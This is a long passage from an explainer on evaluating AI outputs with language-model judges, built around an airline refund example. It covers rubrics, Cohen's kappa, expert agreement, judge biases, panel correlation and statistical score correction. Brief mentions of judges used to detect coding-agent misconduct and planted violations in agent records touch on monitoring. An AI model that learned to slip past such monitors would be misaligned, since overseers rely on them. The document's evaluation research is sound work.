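Suppose the airline's first rubric has a single criterion: "The reply explains the refund well." One grader might pass "You get $270 after the standard deduction" and another might fail it, and both could defend their choice. For the $320 flexible ticket, the tester can replace this criterion with three that a grader can check:

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
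|---|---|---|
| The reply identifies the $50 as a cancellation fee | "less the $50 cancellation fee" | "less $50 in airport tax" |
| It says why the fee applies | "because you cancelled more than 24 hours after booking" | "under our standard terms" |
| It says where the money will go | "to the card you paid with" | "You'll have it soon" |

The rubric also needs a criterion for false statements on other points: "Everything the reply says about the rules agrees with the policy text." A reply that promised a free rebooking would fail it. The judge should answer "not applicable" to both fee criteria for a customer who cancels within 24 hours.

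The rubric omits the amount because a program can check it more reliably. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) follow the same rule in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They give the judge only criteria that a rubric can define, and leave checks against known facts to code.

A rubric with written definitions can make grading much more consistent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of models grade how serious it would be to leave various details out of a medical note. Agreement was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two results came from different pairs of models and different sets of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

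### MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and G-Eval

Zheng and colleagues named the practice LLM-as-a-judge in a 2023 study. They wrote MT-Bench, 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes.

When both picked a winner, GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time, and two people agreed 81% of the time. These figures became the standard argument for using models as judges, but they leave out ties. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the votes in the comparison of GPT-4 with people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on the first turn, and people agreed with one another 63% of the time. Agreement was about 70% when the two models being compared were similar in quality and nearly 100% when they were very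 unequal, so a judge may be least dependable when the choice is close.

The second data source, Chatbot Arena, let members of the public ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. In a sample of 3,000 votes, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used GPT-4 to score single texts, such as summaries. The model first turns a criterion into a series of evaluation steps, then works through the steps and gives a score. Whole-number scores are coarse, so G-Eval weights each possible score by the probability the model gives it:

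score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

If the model assigns a probability of 10% to a rating of 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score is the weighted average, 4.2. G-Eval matched human ratings better than earlier measures of text similarity. The generated steps did not always improve this match, according to *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*.

### Why raw agreement misleads

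Suppose people approve 90 of the assistant's 100 replies. A judge that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time, yet it would never catch a bad reply. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the share of replies on which the two graders agree, and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each grader's overall approval rate. For the judge that approves everything, *p*_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is zero. A second judge approves 86 of the 90 good replies and rejects 6 of the 10 bad ones. It agrees with people 92% of the time, only two points more than the first judge, but its kappa is 0.56.

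Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, ran into this problem while choosing a judge for a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar. Ren compared several judges with physicians' verdicts on whether answers met HealthBench criteria. The kappa values below follow from Ren's percentages:

| Judge | Agreement with physicians | Met criteria it accepted | Unmet criteria it rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
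| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.32 |

GPT-5 has lower raw agreement than a judge that doesn't read the answers. Kappa corrects this, but it ranks Llama 4 Maverick first, even though that judge missed more than half of the unmet criteria. An airline that mainly wants to catch bad explanations should look at the two middle columns separately. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because it was the most balanced.

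Kappa is also hard to interpret when failures are very rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which used judges to look for misconduct by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one criterion but about −0.01 on a rare violation, despite high raw agreement. If 100 transcripts contain one violation, and the judge misses it and flags a harmless transcript instead, agreement is 98% but kappa is −0.01. One violation is too few to show whether the judge can detect violations, so the tester should add more examples of bad behaviour before measuring the judge's agreement with people.

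### How well recent judges agree with experts

Judges have improved greatly on questions with a definite answer. JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. *JudgeBench* (2024) reported that a judge based on GPT-4o picked the correct answer only 57% of the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with a single prompt of their own. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%.

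On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, Norman and colleagues' best judge agreed with people 85% of the time, the same as GPT-4 in 2023. The highest kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.51. The kappa figures seem to include comparisons that people called ties, which the 85% excludes, so the correction for chance explains only part of the gap. Better models may not raise the 85% much, because people agreed with each other only 81% of the time.

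A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench.

Some of the most detailed evidence from specialists comes from medicine. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 physician scores of answers about clinical cases and had eight models grade answers by the same rubrics. On three of five tasks, the best commercial model agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with one another. On the other two, it agreed with them less often than they agreed with one another (87% versus 92%, and 84% versus 95%). No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks.

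The commercial judges also disagreed with one another. Grading the same answers to one set of diagnostic cases under the same rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average score of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 57%. The physicians' average was 74%. If the airline compared its own score with one from another judge, a 15-point gap might be due entirely to the difference in judges.

Buckley and colleagues got better results by training a smaller model on a few physician-scored cases for each task. On those diagnostic cases, its agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61%. Putting scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and lowered agreement on one task from 76% to 67%.

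Agreement with humans also varies between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. A majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than the best judge alone (0.75). For individual criteria, the vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The airline should therefore measure agreement for each line of its rubric, since a judge could have good overall agreement and still be unable to apply one of the criteria.

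### When human graders disagree

When two experts give different verdicts on the same reply, no judge can agree with both, so evaluators have to compare a judge's kappa with the kappa between experts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, compares each judge's kappa with the kappas for all ten pairs of its five experts.

Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other is fair only if both are measured against the same standard. Suppose three human graders and a judge are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of the people will agree on 68% of replies. The majority of the three is right 90% of the time, so the judge will agree with the majority on 74%. The judge therefore looks better than the people, although it is only as accurate as each of them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*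 (2026) found that such mismatches had made judges look as good as people or better. With a matched human baseline, people did better overall on all three benchmarks studied.

A judge model's measured agreement with experts can change greatly depending on how agreement is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

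Model judges sometimes agree with one another more than human graders do, but their agreement doesn't prove that their grades are correct. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three models graded the same 15 answers from Thai bar exams. The average kappa was 0.47 between examiners and 0.71 between models. Three answers on a point that the regulations didn't cover accounted for most of the gap. The models may have shared one reading of an open question.

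Disagreement can also expose a fault in the rubric. If the airline's graders split over whether "our usual fee" identifies the $50 as a cancellation fee, the airline should decide whether it does and add the phrase to the rubric as an example. Other questions, such as whether a reply is too curt, may have no right answer, and a majority vote would hide that.

### What a judge cannot establish

A judge model can't verify the statement "I have refunded $270" from the chat alone. It needs the payment record to check whether the refund was made. It also needs the current policy, because with last year's policy it would approve last year's fee.

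A judge that cannot check facts may reward text that only looks well supported. In Hou and colleagues' data, people could open the sources that each answer cited and the judges could not, but the judges had a stronger preference for answers with varied citations. In the larger of two datasets, a given increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four judges. In their review, Li and colleagues also report that some judges rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors. Other biases can affect a judge's verdict even when it has all the facts.

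A judge also has trouble grading answers to problems it can't solve, and a wrong answer can mislead it even on problems it can solve. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 gradings. That fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem first in the same prompt, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and then used its solution as a reference. Current models are far better at mathematics, but when a task is too hard for the judge, its own solution doesn't help, and a person or a program has to supply the reference.

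Omissions are especially hard to detect because there is no text for the judge to examine. Fox and colleagues (Fox works at an AI evaluation company) started with notes from medical consultations and made a flawed copy of each. They checked how often a judge that had read the consultation scored the flawed copy lower than the original. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79–94% when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt and taking votes didn't solve the problem.

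Listing the facts from the consultation and checking for each one separately worked better than asking "Is anything missing?" Even then, the two best methods flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of complete notes. The airline's rubric already lists the facts that a reply must contain, so its judge can check for each one. But if no criterion covers how long the refund will take, the judge will probably not notice when the assistant leaves that out.

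## Which biases do language-model judges have?

A judge is biased if something irrelevant to quality, such as which answer comes first, shifts its verdicts in a consistent direction. Testers look for biases by running perturbation tests on the judge, changing one irrelevant feature at a time.

| Bias | What the tester does | Sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Shows the same two answers in both orders | The judge picks the first one both times |
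| Length | Pads an answer without adding information | The padded version wins |
| Style | Adds headings, bullet points or a confident tone to the same content | The decorated version wins |
| Self-preference | Has several models grade one answer, including the model that wrote it | The model that wrote it grades it higher than the others do |
| Labels | Swaps statements about who wrote each answer | The verdict follows the label |

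### Position

Suppose the airline wants to choose between two prompts and shows a judge one explanation from each, in both orders. If the judge picks whichever explanation comes first both times, the airline still doesn't know which prompt is better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four openly available model families compare pairs of answers in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs. If a judge's preference doesn't depend on the order and its verdicts are independent, chance reverses at most half of them. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%, so chance can't be the whole explanation. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability *q* would reverse its verdict in *q*² + (1 − *q*)² of pairs, and 78.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 88%. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 reversed 47.3% and 42.1%, which could be chance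 or a milder position bias.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Each judge compared two identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than four percentage points. Newer models may well be less affected, but this test is also easier because the judges could call a tie, the obvious verdict on identical answers. A judge that passes could still favour an answer because of its position when two different answers are close in quality.

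### Length

Soumik also took 50 answers and had a model expand each to nearly three times its length without adding facts. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version, minus the percentage in which it preferred the shorter one. It was +44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −4 for GPT-4o and −12 for Claude Sonnet 4. (One passage of the paper has all five judges preferring concise answers, but it seems to be left over from an earlier calculation that confused length with position.)

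A second test paired 25 complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges correctly preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. But the longer answers may also have been more complete, so comparing ordinary long and short answers doesn't isolate a bias toward longer answers.

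### Formatting and confident tone

The largest bias in Soumik's study was for formatting. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale as before, the preference for Markdown was +76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +10 for GPT-4o.

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik therefore had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The gap is wide, but two people are too few to settle how much formatting should count.

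A stricter test attaches the attractive style to a wrong answer, so that choosing it is clearly an error. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), one set of wrong answers has invented citations and scholarly jargon, and another has professional layout while the correct answers are in plain text. The paper also includes a test for confident tone. The airline could build its own version by adding "as our fare experts have confirmed" to a message that wrongly calls the $50 fee an airport tax. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as model judges.

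### Self-preference and family preference

A judge that ranks its own answers first is not necessarily biased, because those answers may be the best. In Ansari and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but it also had by far the best average rank across all eight judges.

Ansari and colleagues separated the two explanations by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge:

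self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the model that wrote an answer ranks it second and seven other judges rank it fourth on average, the model's self-preference is +2. Subtracting the ranks cancels out the answer's quality because all eight judges rank the same text.

Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the other models' answers, so counting wins would not have revealed its bias towards its own answers.

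The figure of 1.22 slightly overstates how far a judge departs from a neutral ranking, because the other judges aren't neutral either. A judge that moves its own answer up by 1.07 places pushes each of the other seven answers down by about 0.15 places on average, and 1.22 is the sum of the two effects.

The design also can't show that the judges overrate their own answers. A model might have information about a recent treatment that the others lack, and so write a better answer and correctly rank it higher. Or it might have learned something false, repeat it in the answer and miss the error when grading. Physicians could tell these cases apart, but their review of the answers was incomplete.

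Awuni and colleagues studied a related bias, in which a judge favours answers from other models in its own family. No model graded its own answers. The obvious measure is how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others. By that measure, Qwen 2.5 seemed strongly biased (16 percentage points) and Yi 1.5 unbiased (−0.4), but the scores mostly followed the quality of each family's answers. Comparing different judges' support for the same family gave another picture:

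| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Yi's judge gave its own family only average support, but the other judges gave that family much less. The average difference across the four families was 6.7 points. It did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers, though the two people who gave those verdicts agreed on only two-thirds of the answers they graded.

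Familiar wording may explain part of the preference. Text from the judges' own family was more predictable to them: on average, they gave each text fragment about twice the probability. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias, since a judge may give a text both a high probability and a high score for the same underlying reason.

### A study that found no average effect

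In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having ten models choose from 200 ready-made story elements, such as a character or a setting. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements. The same models then scored all 300 selections for originality, coherence and two other qualities on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made each one.

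In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points lower. Much of this difference reflected quality, since most judges rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues estimated an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for quality and for how strict each judge was. This estimate excludes two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion.

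With all ten judges, the same method gave a significant preference of 0.18 points. A further analysis of all ten let the degree of bias vary by judge. It found no significant average effect but wide differences between judges, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point. With that much variation, an average over ten judges has a margin of error of at least 0.3 points either way, by a rough calculation. The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest average bias among judges in general, and its average doesn't show how biased any particular judge is.

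Several design differences could explain why Ansari and colleagues found such a clear effect. Their judges read full answers, so familiar phrasing and formatting could influence them, whereas Chae and colleagues' judges saw sentences that no candidate had written. Ranking also forces a judge to separate answers of nearly equal quality, so a slight preference can move an answer several places. When Ansari and colleagues compared raw scores instead of ranks, self-preference averaged only about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and two judges scored their own answers lower than the other judges did. One of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, still ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, which can happen when a strict judge gives its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones.

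An airline choosing between two models should therefore test the judge it plans to use on text like its own messages and with the same kind of verdict.

### Labels and what judges' explanations leave out

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection as the judge's own or another language model's, and half the labels were false. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made it. All ten judges shifted in this direction. With research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score but slightly lowered the feasibility score, so the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

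Other labels also change verdicts. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of stories or factual answers with invented labels, then swapped the labels within each pair. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950 than when the labels were swapped. For Qwen3-235B, swapping labels that described the writers as "educated" and "uneducated" made a difference of 74 points. Gender and ethnicity labels had little effect.

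A date can be legitimate evidence about a scientific claim, since a claim from 1950 may be outdated, but it is hard to see why a date should decide which story is better. The judges also rarely mentioned the dates. None of Claude 3 Haiku's explanations for the dated stories referred to them. On factual answers, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points with the dates, but it never mentioned them.

A judge that does mention a label isn't necessarily influenced by it. Qwen3-235B referred to ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, yet swapping those labels changed its choices by only three points. So the airline has to look for a judge's biases by changing the label and comparing the verdicts, not by reading the explanations. These six judges are old, and newer ones may react less strongly to labels or explain their verdicts better.

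### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

The research organisation RAND has released software that generates such tests for any judge. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tried it on four judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (replaced by Claude Opus 4.5 on one benchmark). A language model edited responses from four benchmarks in several ways:

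- **Label flip:** it rewrote the response so that the correct verdict reversed.
- **Layout:** it added or removed blank lines, extra spaces or indentation.
- **Paraphrase:** it changed the wording and kept the meaning.
- **Length:** it made the response longer or shorter with the same content.

Another test gave the judge identical copies of a response. The score is the percentage of verdicts that match the expected one. This table averages the four judges on PERSUADE (student essays graded from 1 to 6), HarmBench (harmful content) and FORTRESS (misuse that threatens public safety):

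| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout, average of three tests | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Label flip | not used | 63.3% | 50.0% |

No judge was uniformly reliable. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally did more harm than wording changes, except on FORTRESS. On PERSUADE, however, the judges did no better on identical copies than on copies with a new layout, so their low scores may come from random variation or disagreement with the original grades rather than from the layout. HarmBench provides better evidence that layout matters, because judges scored about 13 points lower on copies with a new layout than on identical copies. The 50% label-flip result on FORTRESS is also worrying,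 because guessing between two verdicts would give the same score.

Most of these tests used only about ten items. Five correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%, so the differences between individual judges could easily be due to chance.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of records of agents at work, with 16 items per test. Three judges each caught 14 of 16 planted violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 acceptable records, while the other judges flagged one each. An airline would care about these differences because missed violations let bad conduct through and false flags waste reviewers' time, but it would need many more records to confirm them.

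### Judges in other languages

A judge that works well in English may do worse in a customer's language. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged them, for example by cutting sentences or changing numbers. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then chose between the original and the damaged version in both orders:

| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred a copy padded with repeated sentences |
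|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25.0% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% |

In Swahili, the original's win rate differed by only eight points between the two positions, which is too little to support KC's conclusion that the judge's verdicts depended more on order than on quality. Many of the inconsistent verdicts may be random. The damage may also have been easier to spot in some languages than in others. One edit removes capitalised words and similar terms, but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters.

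The figures come from one small judge and ten original answers per language, so they are only a warning. An airline that serves customers in Swahili should test its judge on Swahili messages before relying on the verdicts.

### How well the remedies work

Soumik compared several remedies on MT-Bench, where the human verdicts include ties, and on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial attractions. Averaged over the five judges, agreement with the human or correct verdict was:

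| Remedy | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Judge both orders, and call a tie if the verdicts differ | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Score five criteria before choosing | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Reason step by step | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| All three together | 68.2% | 70.9% |

**Order swapping** helped on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong. Part of that loss is an artefact of the scoring, because when a judge's verdict reverses with the order, one of the two verdicts is right, and a single run would often get credit by luck. Calling a tie gives up that credit but shows that the verdict depended on the order, so the airline could send those pairs to a person. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) also tests an "Equal" option, which lets the judge declare a tie rather than pick arbitrarily.

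Swapping the order of the answers can't correct a preference for long or formatted answers, since the judge will pick the same answer in both orders. Reasoning step by step reduced the bias for Markdown from 76 to 60 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 in Claude Sonnet 4, but both biases were still large. Soumik recommends removing the formatting before grading, which a short program can do. No remedy reduced the bias for length in all the judges.

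**Explicit rubrics** do little against self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked judges to rank the answers to each of 100 questions overall, self-preference was 1.26 positions, almost the same as with the rubric. Their criteria were broad, such as accuracy and clinical usefulness, but they cite a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues in which judges favoured their own answers even on objective yes-or-no criteria.

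**Hiding the author's name** is easy, and the label experiments are a good reason to do it, but it doesn't remove self-preference. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names, and revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, by 0.09 positions.

**A judge from another developer** avoids direct self-preference. If the airline is choosing between a model from OpenAI and one from Google, it should use a judge from neither. The judge's developer matters less when the airline tracks a single assistant over time with the same judge, because a constant bias raises every score by a similar amount and largely cancels out. It matters again if the airline switches the assistant to a model from the judge's family.

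Language-model judges from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges from different companies with Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the judges erred independently. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

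Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of the rubric. On the graded scales, the human raters had instructions that the judges didn't see, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the raters.

### Why panels help less when judges share errors

A panel has several judges grade the same output and takes the majority verdict. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But if all nine wrongly accept "our standard deduction" as a clear description of the $50 cancellation fee, the majority verdict is wrong too.

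Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much a panel loses in this way. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, three judges would be worth 1.7, and no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

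The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the value of a panel, because a tester without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average. People also disagreed on many of the questions. When only a slim majority of people chose the "correct" answer, judges that share the minority's reading count as making the same error.

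Larger panels hardly help. Li, Yu and Li tested 32 judges on the same three kinds of question in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (September 2026). By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. The split of their votes matched the split among the human graders about as well as the votes of two to four randomly chosen people would.

Choosing the panel's members well helps a little. For panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate judges, then replaced at most two that tended to repeat the others' errors with weaker judges that were less similar to the rest of the panel. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They used the correct answers to choose the replacements, so a tester would need human-labelled examples to do the same.

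Panels are more useful against biases that differ between judges. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for shorter answers would partly offset Llama's preference for longer ones, but a vote among Soumik's five judges wouldn't remove the strong preference for Markdown that four of them shared. Family preference can also cancel out if each candidate's family has equal weight on the panel. Otherwise, the choice of judges can decide the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel with ones in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed.

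The airline would probably gain less from adding another judge model than from adding a check that fails in different ways. For example, a program can compare the fee stated in a message with the fee in the policy, and a person can read a sample of the messages that every judge approved.

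## Can a judge's errors be measured and corrected?

The airline can measure its judge's errors by having people grade a sample of the same messages. Some papers call this human-labelled sample a calibration set. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the human grades gives its sensitivity, the share of good messages it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad messages it rejects. The airline can use these rates to correct the judge's average score, but it still won't know which individual verdicts were wrong.

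### How judge errors distort a score

Suppose a share *t* of the assistant's messages are good, and the judge has sensitivity *q*₁ and specificity *q*₀. It accepts good messages at the rate *q*₁ and bad ones at the rate 1 − *q*₀, so on average it reports

expected score = *t* × *q*₁ + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *q*₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If 500 of 1,000 messages are good, this judge accepts 450 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones, so the assistant scores 60%. If an update raises the number of good messages to 600, the judge accepts 540 good ones and 120 bad ones, and the score rises to 66%. The airline therefore sees an improvement of six points when the assistant has improved by ten.

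The same judge can overrate one system and underrate another. It wrongly rejects 10% of good messages and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones, so if 750 of 1,000 messages are good, it makes 75 mistakes of each kind and they cancel out. It overrates systems that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates those that are right more often, so an assistant that is right 90% of the time scores only 84%.

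Grading more messages only makes the wrong figure more precise. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge on 1,000 outputs at a time. For most values of the true score, the ordinary 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If *p* is the raw score, solving the formula above for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

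Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the example judge, a raw score of 70% becomes (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.6, or 66.7%.

The corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because the airline has only estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge alone grades *n* messages, and the human-labelled set contains *m*₁ good messages and *m*₀ bad ones. The standard error of the corrected score is then approximately

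SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

With 2,500 judged messages and 100 labelled messages of each kind, the corrected score is 66.7% ± 8.7 points. The usual formula for the raw score gives a margin of ±1.8 points. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected score's margin would be ±8.2 points, so only more human labels can narrow it much.

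Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels, split equally between correct and incorrect outputs, give an interval less than ten points wide when the raw score is 30% and the number of judge verdicts is unlimited. That estimate looks optimistic, because their formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 labels and requires about 360 labels to get below ten. Even the 13-point width is reduced by a cutoff: at these error rates, a raw score of 30% means a true score of zero, and the method removes the part of the interval below zero. For a raw score of 70%, 200 labels give an interval about 17 points wide.

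Dividing the labels unequally between correct and incorrect outputs can help. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, making a rough estimate of the judge's error rates, and dividing the remaining labels accordingly. For the example judge, a raw score of 30% would mean labelling about 160 incorrect outputs and 40 correct ones, because most of the outputs are incorrect and the judge is worse at recognising those.

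Someone has to read the messages to know which ones are bad. If 5% of the airline's messages are bad, people have to read about 2,000 to find 100. The airline could write bad messages itself, but invented mistakes may be easier for the judge to spot than real ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error on the labelled messages and corrects its score on the rest by that amount:

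corrected score = judge's score on unlabelled messages + (people's score − judge's score on labelled messages)

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of the 2,500 unlabelled messages. On 200 other messages, chosen at random and labelled by people, the judge accepts 71% and people accept 67%. The judge's rate is four points too high on the labelled messages, so subtracting four points from 70% gives a corrected score of 66%. The same method works for ratings on a scale, such as one to five.

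A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

corrected score = people's score + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled messages − judge's score on labelled messages)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 gives the human score alone. The tester estimates from the data which λ gives the smallest variance. If a judge can barely distinguish good messages from bad ones, that λ is close to zero, so the judge does little harm to the estimate.

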